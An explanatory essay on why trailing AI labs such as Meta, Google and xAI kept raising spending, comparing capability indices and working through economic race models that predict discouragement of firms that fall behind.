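# Catch-up spending by trailing AI labs and the prediction that they would give up

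## Leading and trailing AI labs, and the meaning of catch-up spending

Catch-up spending is the money an AI company spends on chips, data centers, staff and acquisitions to close the gap between its models and the best ones available. It became a large item in company budgets after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and several much bigger firms found themselves behind. Economists were already studying research races, in which firms compete to reach a discovery first, and many who have modeled them conclude that a firm that falls behind will cut its effort or drop out because winning has become less likely or more costly. This discouragement prediction fits poorly with what Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI did next.

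Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spent more after its AI models fell further behind. In July 2024 its best model was about one point below the top of a capability index maintained by Epoch AI, a research group. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 to a weak reception. Maverick, the stronger of its two models, scored 133, against 147 for OpenAI's o3, released the same month. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts expected about $140 billion for all of 2026, almost double the year before. Over the same four quarters, free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. To keep paying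 for its investments, Meta said it would move money out of its virtual reality business and create a new class of stock.

Whether any of this refutes the prediction depends on how far behind Meta really was, and on what comparison hides in the word "more".

### What goes into a frontier model

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any released AI model has reached at a given date. Leading labs have a model at that level, while trailing labs are those whose best model is measurably below it. These models are large language models, programs whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers. A lab trains a model by running vast amounts of text, code and practice problems through it to set those numbers. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, took very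 roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Arithmetic on that scale requires many specialized chips, and the chips require buildings with power, cooling and fast connections. The same machines run experiments before a big training run and process customers' requests after it. So a catch-up campaign usually shows up first in capital expenditure.

A good model takes more than chips. Epoch estimates that xAI used about eight times as much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as OpenAI used for GPT-5, released a month later, yet Grok 4 scored three points lower. In December 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek roughly matched Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the computation. Epoch marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, so the ratios may be far off. Even so, a good deal must depend on the methods for choosing data, designing the training and deciding what to try next. Few people know these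 methods, which is why trailing labs bid for researchers as well as chips. Methods also spread, so a late lab can sometimes match an older model with much less computation.

The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A lab that kept buying the same amount of computing each quarter would see its share of new capacity halve in that time. Chinese labs compete with much less computing capacity than American labs. About 10 percent of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 has gone to China, and 72 percent has gone to the United States.

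### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Labs test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A single benchmark is poorly suited to comparing models over many years. Epoch AI notes that the top models tend to max one out within one to three years, after which it no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

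The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits all of them together from the observed scores with this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch's worked example, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The fit estimates difficulty and slope from overlapping results, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they have taken none of the same tests.

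Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, Epoch observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems could complete. By that rule, Maverick's 14-point deficit corresponded to about a sevenfold difference in task length.

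A gap in points can also be converted into time. Since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. At that average pace, Maverick was a year behind o3. Another method is to look up when the frontier first reached the trailing model's score. OpenAI's first reasoning models passed Maverick's score of 133 on September 12, 2024, less than seven months before Maverick came out. The two results differ because the frontier jumped that September and then climbed steadily. Both methods are valid, so a claim that a lab is "n months behind" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

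The index has weaknesses that matter for judging who trails. Developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do so more aggressively. If they do, the published gap between open-weight and closed models is too small. Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but Epoch later listed it at 169, a difference equivalent to two or three months of progress. An overall score can also hide differences between skills. In Lee's analysis, Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

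### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The other common measure comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, and is simpler to compute. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the measure is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. It leans toward tasks that models must use tools to complete. In one evaluation, for example, models produce finished documents for simulated business projects that run over several weeks.

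An average score can hide large differences in how well a model does across subjects. Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4, from the French lab Mistral, averages 26.0, with 40.6 on knowledge work, 31.7 on general knowledge, 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science.

Scores also can't be compared across versions of this index. Artificial Analysis replaces evaluations as models master them, and VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 left the top models at 50 or below. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was in first place with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led in October with 58, a lower score almost certainly because the test had become harder. The index is useful for ranking labs on a given day, but it is a poor way to track a gap over years, and the ECI is better for that purpose.

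### Where the labs stand

The table compares the main labs like for like, using Epoch's data from September 1, 2026. The last column shows the number of months between the frontier first reaching a given score and the trailing lab releasing a model with that score.

| Lab | Best model on the ECI | Score | Points behind the top | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
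| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | level |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |

Every score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the order in the lower half of the table isn't meaningful. The gap to the top is still meaningful, because the 90 percent ranges for xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all end below where Fable 5's begins. Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied.

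Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, three points below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Google had come to the lead since February. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, widening Argon's gap to eight points. Epoch reported on November 17 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2. Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) judged only a small improvement on the previous version. Its own index ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. At the start of December, Anthropic and OpenAI lead and Google trails them. Fable 5.2 is also about six points above the trend of 14 points a year. If the frontier has sped up, a gap of a given number of points now represents less time than it did.

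Meta is harder to place. Its Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) still found it behind the frontier on knowledge work. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the stronger version scored 56, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra. Yet Astra shared first place on the ECI that same month. The rankings probably differ because the indexes use different mixes of tests, so whether Meta was ahead of OpenAI that month depended on the index. Either way, Meta was much closer to the frontier than it had been in April 2025.

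The two indices agree better on the Chinese labs. Simon Willison noted in August that the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese lab, each scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, ten points below Claude Opus 5. Mantell and Stewart place Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, six to seven months behind the best closed models on a cybersecurity version of the ECI.

No lab should expect to keep first place for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If a lab orders a data center because it is behind, the best models will have improved by the time the building opens, and the leader will probably have changed.

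### Three meanings of "spends more"

When people say that a trailing lab spends more, they may mean more than it spent before it fell behind, more than it would have spent if it hadn't fallen behind, or more than the leader spends. One of these can easily be true when the others are false.

A trailing lab's budget can grow, or exceed the leader's, even when falling behind has reduced its spending. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion one year, falls behind, and spends $16 billion the next, during a boom in which it would have spent $20 billion had it kept up. Its budget has grown by 60 percent but is $4 billion lower than it would have been. Or suppose a conglomerate that spends $60 billion falls behind a start-up that spends $30 billion, and cuts its budget to $50 billion. It still outspends the leader, but the cut matches the discouragement prediction. A small entrant, meanwhile, might raise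 its spending from $2 billion to $6 billion because it is behind a leader that spends $40 billion. This is escalation, a rise in spending after falling behind, even though the leader still spends far more.

The discouragement prediction is that a firm tries less hard when it is behind than it would if it were level with the leader. Of the three claims about a trailing lab's spending, only the claim that it spent more than it would have if level directly contradicts this prediction. If the lab spent more than before, it did not quit, but this is evidence against it having cut back only if nothing else changed, such as the size of the prize or the supply of money. A lab that spent more than the leader can still be discouraged, since it may have more money to begin with. Outspending the leader does bear on a narrower result of some formal models, that the follower invests less than the leader.

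Meta's capital expenditure is also hard to compare with the leader's if the leader rents its computing. Capital expenditure covers the chips and buildings that a company owns, whereas a lab that rents from a cloud provider records most of the cost as an operating expense.

Meta spent more than before, but Gerut also quotes an estimate from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that total spending on technology infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, which is also almost a doubling. Meta's spending therefore grew at about the same pace as that of the industry, where both leaders and followers were building. We can't tell from these totals whether Meta spent more because it was behind. It might have spent the same amount, or even a little more, if Llama 4 had been a great success.

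## What race models predict for a firm that falls behind

Economists can use a formal model to separate the effect of falling behind from everything else that changes a firm's budget, by comparing what the same firm does when it is behind and when it is level. They have done this for patent races, multi-round contests, and industries in which firms keep catching up with each other. Under the usual assumptions, the trailing firm in all of these tries less hard than it would if it were level. Whether it quits, and whether it tries less hard than the leader, depends on the model.

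### Patent races

In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins the only prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a small head start drives a rival out. In its simplest model, two equally efficient firms either do research at a fixed yearly cost or stop for good. The longer a firm has been doing research, the better its chance of making the discovery at any given moment. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and research costs $10 billion a year. A firm then loses money on average until its chance of success passes about 10 percent a year, so the early years are an investment that pays off only if the firm stays in.

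Suppose the prize would cover the research costs of one firm, but not of two firms that both race to the end. In the model, the firm that started later always drops out. If both kept going, the early starter would be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against an active rival, and from then on it would never quit. The late starter, with slightly less experience, would still expect a loss at that point and would have to leave. Because it can foresee this, it leaves at once rather than pay for research until then. The head start can be as short as a day. Economists call this result ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

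Vowing to stay in the race whatever happens doesn't help the late starter, because Fudenberg and colleagues allow only threats that a firm would actually carry out. If firms could bind themselves in advance, the late starter might commit to the race and the early starter might leave. The result also requires a prize too small to repay both firms' research, since otherwise neither would have a reason to quit.

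Immediate exit also depends on the trailing firm having no way to jump ahead. To stay in the race, the firm needs a chance of becoming the favorite, because even a fair chance of winning by luck isn't enough to keep it in. Fudenberg and colleagues give it that chance by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary discovery and then the patentable invention. A firm that is behind in the first stage may still make the preliminary discovery first, and the former leader may then drop out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the trailing firm quits at the start, stays until a certain date, or stays unless the leader finishes the first stage early enough. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a contest in which players can make risky moves. A follower that is not far behind stays in and gambles on catching up, but it exits immediately if the gamble carries no real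 uncertainty.

A trailing firm can also catch up before the leader notices. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. In each period a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Say the prize is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step to finish and the trailing firm needs two. If the leader takes one step and the trailing firm takes two, they tie and each has a 50% chance of winning. If both take two, the leader wins.

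Both firms have to choose at random here. If the trailing firm were certain to quit, the leader would save money by going slowly, and then a sprint would be worth 50 − 20 = 30 to the trailing firm. If it were certain to sprint, the leader would sprint too, and the trailing firm would lose the 20 it spent. With these numbers, the leader sprints 60 percent of the time, while the trailing firm quits 76 percent of the time and otherwise sprints. Its average gain is zero either way. A firm two or more steps behind always quits, however big the prize, because even a sprint would leave it behind, in a position worth nothing. The shorter the delay in information, the smaller the gap at which a trailing firm will still compete. AI labs face such a delay, since they often learn how good a rival's model is only when the rival releases it.

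Other models let firms vary their effort rather than only choose whether to quit. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race. The leader does more research, and both firms increase their research if the follower draws level.

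The size of the effect is easiest to see in Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that solves a tug-of-war. The prize goes to the first firm to get a given number of stages ahead. A firm that makes effort x completes stages at an average rate of x and pays x²/2 for as long as it keeps that up. For a prize of 1 and a finish many stages away, the solution is:

| Stages between the firms | Leader's effort | Trailing firm's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
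|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.152 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 89% |

A leader that is n stages ahead works 2ⁿ times as hard as its rival, so a small lead tends to grow. The trailing firm never stops completely, but by the third stage its effort is negligible. The leader slows down too, because it has little to fear by then and Vickers assumes it loses nothing by waiting for the prize. A leader that wanted the prize soon would presumably slow down less.

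Vickers observes that few real competitions are tugs-of-war, so he also solves a race in which the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages wins. When each firm has one stage left, both make an effort of 0.667. If one of them has two stages left, it makes an effort of 0.250 against the leader's 0.378, and the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. If the trailing firm has three stages left, its effort falls to 0.069 and the leader's to 0.170. A firm that is one stage behind, with two left, will therefore more than double its effort when it draws level.

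### Contests of several rounds

A race can also be a series of battles, like the sets of a tennis match. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad 2010) surveys such contests and finds that a discouragement effect is common in them. Players put little effort into a battle if winning it would only lead to another that takes a lot of effort.

The best-of-three contest is the smallest example. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) solve a general version in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* and test it in a laboratory. In the simplest case, the overall winner gets a prize of 1, winning a single round carries no prize, and each side's chance of winning a round is its share of the total effort in that round. Both sides pay for their effort whether they win or lose. One can solve the contest by working backward from the last round.

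Suppose each side has won one round. A player who spends x against a rival's y can expect

x / (x + y) − x

An extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by y / (x + y)², and the player keeps adding effort until that gain equals the unit's cost of 1. The two sides are in the same position, so x = y. The condition becomes 1/(4x) = 1, and each spends 1/4. Each wins half the time, so the right to play the last round is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

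Now go back one round, to the point where one side leads by one win to none. If the leader wins, it gets the whole prize of 1. If it loses, it goes into the last round, which is worth 1/4. It therefore has 3/4 at stake. The trailing side gets nothing if it loses and a last round worth 1/4 if it wins, so it has only 1/4 at stake. When two sides have V and W at stake, the same reasoning as before gives these efforts:

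V²W / (V + W)² and VW² / (V + W)²

With V = 3/4 and W = 1/4, the leader spends 9/64 and the trailing side 3/64. The leader has a 75 percent chance of winning the round, which would end the contest.

The same method solves the first round. Being one win up is worth 43/64 and being one down is worth 1/64, so both players have 42/64 at stake and spend a quarter of that, about 0.164. The player that loses the first round cuts its spending to 0.047 in the second. If it wins the second, it spends 0.25 in the third, more than five times what it spent in the second.

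In this contest, the trailing side spends less than the leader entirely because the last round is expensive, which makes drawing level worth little. Suppose that a free coin toss settled the last round instead. Drawing level would then be worth 1/2 to the trailing side, and the leader would also have 1/2 at stake, since a loss would reduce its expected prize from 1 to 1/2. Both would spend 1/8 in the second round, even though the trailing side would still need two wins in a row.

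The trailing side's effort falls less when luck matters more. Konrad analyzes a contest without luck, in which the side that spends more always wins the round. At one win each, the players spend so much that on average they use up the entire prize, so the last round is worth nothing to either of them. A side that is one win down therefore has nothing to gain from drawing level, and it spends nothing. Mago and colleagues represent luck with an exponent r on each side's effort, where a lower r means that effort matters less. With no prize for single rounds, the trailing side's effort in their model is (2 − r) / (2 + r) of the leader's, which is one third at r = 1, as above, and two thirds at r = 0.4.

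### The step-by-step model

A step-by-step model fits competition between AI labs better than a patent race or a best-of-three contest, which end when somebody wins. The labs have so far released one AI model after another, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. In a step-by-step model, a trailing firm must draw level with the leader before it can overtake, and the competition has no final round. The best-known version comes from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), a paper on how the strength of competition in an industry affects the amount of innovation.

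The model has two firms that sell the same kind of product and are either level or one step apart. A leader earns a profit of p₁ per unit of time, each of two level firms earns p₀, and a trailing firm earns p₋. A firm that makes effort n advances one step at an average rate of n, at a cost of n²/2 per unit of time. A trailing firm also advances at a rate h for free, by copying the leader. A level firm's effort is n₀, and a trailing firm's is n₋.

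Let V₁, V₀ and V₋ be the values of leading, being level and trailing, and let r now stand for the interest rate. The return on each position must equal its current profit, plus the gains and minus the losses that the firm can expect from a change of position, minus the cost of research:

rV₁ = p₁ − (n₋ + h)(V₁ − V₀)

rV₀ = p₀ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋) − n₀²/2

rV₋ = p₋ + (n₋ + h)(V₀ − V₋) − n₋²/2

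In the second line, the first n₀ is the firm's own effort and the second is its rival's. The two are equal because the firms are identical. Each firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the value of gaining a step. With a cost of n²/2, n₀ = V₁ − V₀ and n₋ = V₀ − V₋.

Subtract the second equation from the first, put in these two conditions and set the interest rate to zero. The terms in n₋ cancel, which leaves

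n₀²/2 + h·n₀ = p₁ − p₀

and therefore

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2(p₁ − p₀))

Subtracting the third equation from the second in the same way gives

n₋²/2 + (h + n₀)·n₋ = p₀ − p₋ + n₀²/2

and therefore

n₋ = −(h + n₀) + √((h + n₀)² + 2(p₀ − p₋) + n₀²)

The right-hand side of the equation for n₋²/2 contains the two rewards for drawing level. The first is the extra profit, p₀ − p₋. The second is the net value of being able to try for the lead, n₀²/2.

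With h = 0.1, p₁ = 1, p₀ = 0.5 and p₋ = 0, a level firm makes an effort of 0.90 and a trailing firm 0.68. Costs rise with the square of effort, so research spending falls proportionally more, from 0.41 to 0.23. The trailing firm earns nothing in the meantime, so it runs at a loss until it catches up. A trailing firm makes less effort than a level one whenever p₋ is zero and two level firms together earn no more than a leader does alone. These conditions hold in every case that Aghion and colleagues consider.

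In the paper's model, the trailing firm does all the research and the leader does none. The leader has nothing to gain from research because, if it moved another step ahead, its rival would automatically learn its previous technology and still be only one step behind. The abstract states that competition "discourages laggard firms from innovating", but this doesn't mean that they give up. Although a trailing firm does less research than a firm level with its rival would, it always outspends the leader, the reverse of what Harris and Vickers found. If a trailing AI lab spends more on research than the leading one, that is evidence against the patent-race models and is what this model predicts.

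What Aghion and colleagues mean by discouragement is the effect of fiercer competition. When level firms compete harder on price, p₀ falls. Escaping from a level position becomes more valuable, and reaching one becomes less so. With the other numbers unchanged, the efforts are:

| Profit of each level firm (p₀) | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a trailing firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
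| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.32 | 0.52 |

Even in the last row, where drawing level brings no profit, the trailing firm makes about 40 percent as much effort as a firm that is level with its rival, because it wants the chance to lead. Similarly, drawing level in the best-of-three contest is worth little if the fight that follows takes a lot of effort.

In this model, the trailing firm always catches up eventually, and either firm is then equally likely to take the next lead. In a tug-of-war, by contrast, the leader tends to pull further ahead. With the baseline numbers, one firm is behind about 70 percent of the time. With p₀ at zero, the share rises to about 81 percent because level firms break away faster and trailing firms take longer to close the gap.

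The idle leader is the least realistic part of the model. Leading AI labs do research, and they don't hand over the methods behind their last AI model each time they release a new one. Aghion and colleagues limit the gap to one step in order to get exact formulas. They note that a 2001 version, in which the gap can grow without limit, has no such solution. The idle leader follows from that simplification, so it is weak evidence about how a real leader would behave. The discouragement prediction rests on comparing a trailing firm with one that is level with its rival, and that comparison depends less directly on the leader being idle.

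### Assumptions behind the prediction

These models differ, but the prediction that a trailing firm will cut its effort or quit rests largely on five assumptions. If one of these assumptions does not hold, a trailing firm may have reason to spend more.

- There is one prize, and the runner-up gets no part of it. A patent race has no second place that a firm could live on. The step-by-step model replaces the single prize with a stream of profits, but as long as one firm leads, it takes all of them.
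- A firm that loses misses the prize and the money it has spent, and nothing else. Aghion and colleagues set the trailing firm's profit at zero and never below it. None of the firms has an older business that a rival's success could damage.
- Spending has no resale value. A firm that leaves the race gets nothing back for its equipment or its knowledge, so it has to recover the whole cost by winning or by drawing level.
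- The owners want to maximize expected profit. They take no pleasure in winning for its own sake, and they won't keep a project going out of pride. They also never run short of money. Mago and colleagues point out that most theoretical models leave out budget limits, on the argument that firms can borrow fairly easily. A trailing firm in these models cuts back because further spending isn't worth it, even though it could afford more.
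- Each firm knows how far ahead or behind it is. Immediate exit in the simplest patent race requires both firms to follow each other's progress without delay, and a lag of one period is enough to keep a firm that is one step behind in the race some of the time. AI labs can disagree even about models that are already public, since the main indexes sometimes rank them differently.

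## Assumptions under which a trailing firm spends more

The one-step model of Aghion and colleagues is simple enough to re-solve with one assumption changed at a time. In the baseline, a leader earns 1 per unit of time, two firms that are level earn 0.5 each, and a trailing firm earns nothing and copies the leader for free at a rate of 0.1. The discouragement prediction holds if a trailing firm makes less effort than a level one.

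| Change from the baseline | Effort of a trailing firm | Effort of a level firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| A trailing firm loses 1 per unit of time | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Free copying is five times as fast | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Catch-up research costs half as much | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| One catch-up success in five takes the lead outright | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| A trailing firm earns 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
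| Both firms recover half of their research costs | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| The founder values not being behind at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The founder values being first at 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.32 |

Four of the eight changes reverse the prediction. Two of the others, faster free copying and an income for the runner-up, make the trailing firm try less hard than in the baseline.

### A loss for the firm that falls behind

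A losing penalty is a loss beyond missing the prize. If a trailing firm loses 1 per unit of time, p₋ is −1 and the extra profit from drawing level, p₀ − p₋, rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The trailing firm's research spending then triples, from 0.23 to 0.71. A level firm's effort doesn't change, because the penalty has two effects on the value of a lead that cancel exactly. It makes a lead more valuable by making a level position more dangerous, but it also makes leads shorter because the trailing firm tries harder. Trailing and level firms make the same effort when p₋ is about −0.41, so a loss of about two fifths of the leader's profit is enough to remove the discouragement of being behind.

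The penalty works this way only if the firm can't escape it by quitting. The model doesn't let firms quit, but a real firm that loses money running a chatbot can close it, and a larger loss gives it more reason to do so. A search company that loses advertising to a rival's chatbot, however, can't avoid that loss by quitting. Catching up must also prevent the loss. If AI takes 1 from every firm's older business no matter who leads, all three profits fall by 1 and the efforts return to 0.68 and 0.90.

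In the best-of-three contest, the effect of a penalty for losing depends on who faces it. If both sides face a penalty of 1 for losing overall, winning instead of losing is worth 2 rather than 1. This has the same effect as doubling the prize, so every stake doubles and so does all spending. After the first round, the leader spends 9/32 and the trailing side 3/32, still a ratio of 3 to 1.

Now suppose that only the side that lost the first round would pay the penalty. At one win each, it would have 2 at stake and its rival 1. By the formulas for unequal stakes, it would spend 4/9 and its rival 2/9, and the last round would be worth −1/9 to it and 1/9 to its rival. One round earlier, the stakes are therefore:

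leader: 1 − 1/9 = 8/9

trailing side: −1/9 − (−1) = 8/9

Both sides spend a quarter of that, or 2/9. The trailing side spends nearly five times as much as it did without the penalty, and its chance of winning the contest rises from 1/8 to 1/3. Its spending still drops slightly after it falls behind, from 0.227 in the first round to 0.222 in the second, so the penalty prevents a large cut but doesn't cause escalation. In the one-step model, drawing level ends the loss at once, but here it only leads to another expensive round.

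In the one-sided case, a large company trails a start-up whose product could damage the older business that earns the large company's profits, such as search advertising. The start-up has no such business to lose. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls cloud companies' capital expenditure partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose corporate customers and partnerships with AI developers. It also warns that defensive spending can destroy value if the new capacity earns little. The paper's payback test compares AI revenue with depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital, but leaves out any older revenue that the data center saved. A company that fails the test can therefore be poorer than it was before the race but still better off than if it had stayed out.

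Gelder's *From Custer to Thermopylae* (2014) adds a penalty for losing to a race of many rounds, where the side that spends more in a round always wins it. The players also discount the future, so they care less about a loss the later it comes. The trailing side makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, and the leader defends its lead if the last stand threatens it.

Discounting can give a trailing side a reason to spend. In a best-of-three contest without luck, two sides with one win each spend so much on the deciding round that neither expects to end up better off than if it had lost. If defeat brings a loss of 1 whenever it comes, the trailing side has no reason to fight to draw level. But if delaying defeat by a round reduces that loss by 10 percent, surviving the round is worth 0.1, and the trailing side will spend something to survive.

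Gelder finds that close races are common when the penalty is large relative to the prize, and that landslides occur when the prize is relatively large. The first result also holds in the one-step model, where a penalty of 1 reduces the share of time that one firm is behind from 70 percent to 58 percent.

### Cheaper ways to catch up

A trailing lab can read published methods, hire people who built the leader's models, and train on those models' outputs. The effect on its spending depends on whether catching up becomes free or only cheaper. When free copying is five times as fast, the trailing firm catches up about 23 percent sooner on average but does less research of its own, because waiting has become a good alternative.

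Cheaper research has the opposite effect. Let a trailing firm pay c·n₋²/2 for its effort, with c below 1, while a level firm pays the full cost. The two conditions for the efforts become

n₀²/2 + h·n₀ + (1 − c)·n₀·n₋ = p₁ − p₀

c·n₋²/2 + c·(h + n₀)·n₋ = p₀ − p₋ + n₀²/2

With c = 0.5, each unit of effort is cheaper for the trailing firm, but its effort rises so much that its spending still increases from 0.23 to 0.30. The new term in the first line lowers the level firm's effort, because a lead is worth less if a rival can erase it cheaply. The same firm would spend only 0.15 if it were level, so falling behind doubles its spending.

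The computation needed to reach a given capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 or 60 times, depending on how it averages the data, and forecasts about 20 for the next year. At tenfold a year, a lab six months behind needs about a third of the computation the leader used to reach the same capability, but it still has to pay for the progress the leader has made since.

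Much of this fall probably comes from better training data, but some new methods also help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A lab that learns such a method needs many chips to get its full benefit. With methods like these, catching up is cheaper but still costs money, which is the case where a trailing firm spends more.

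Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is closer to free copying. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of the computation. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a competitor that buys n tokens (small pieces of text) from the leading model and trains on them. The quality of its own model is

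q = q_max − k / nᵗ

where k and t are positive constants and t is below 1. Each extra token adds less than the one before, and q_max is below the leader's quality. The authors assume that ceiling rather than deriving it, on the ground that a copy can't contain information that the original lacks. If they are right, distillation suits a lab that wants a cheap product slightly worse than the best. A lab that wants the lead has to pay for its own research as well.

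All the cheap routes probably become less useful as the gap closes. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower moves at a speed of a + δG, where a is its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads. Let u be the ratio of spread to own research at the start, δG/a. If the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up, divided by its original lag, is

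(1 + u)·ln(1 + u) / u

The paper takes a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a six-month lag, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which gives a u of about 3.9. Spread would then supply about 80 percent of the follower's speed at the start and almost none at the end. The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, because the inputs are proposed values rather than measurements. If the formula is roughly right, a lab can close most of its gap with the frontier cheaply, but closing the last few months is expensive.

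### Overtaking in one move

Suppose that one in five of a trailing firm's successes puts it in the lead instead of drawing it level. Its reward for a success is then V₀ − V₋ plus a fifth of V₁ − V₀, and its effort rises slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A level firm's effort falls much further, from 0.90 to 0.70, because a firm that takes the lead can now drop to last place after a single success by its rival. The trailing firm now makes more effort than the level firm, which reverses the prediction, mainly because the level firm's effort has fallen.

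Something like this happened in 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on March 31, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The previous record was 142.7, held by OpenAI's o1. The two models' error ranges overlap, so Google may only have matched OpenAI. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 days later.

A new generation of methods would give a trailing lab its best chance to jump ahead, since experience with the old methods would count for less, but such generations seem to be rare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, with long periods of small refinements between big changes. A lab that counts on jumping ahead should therefore spend heavily when a new approach appears and save its money in between, so this explanation fits poorly with steady growth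 in spending.

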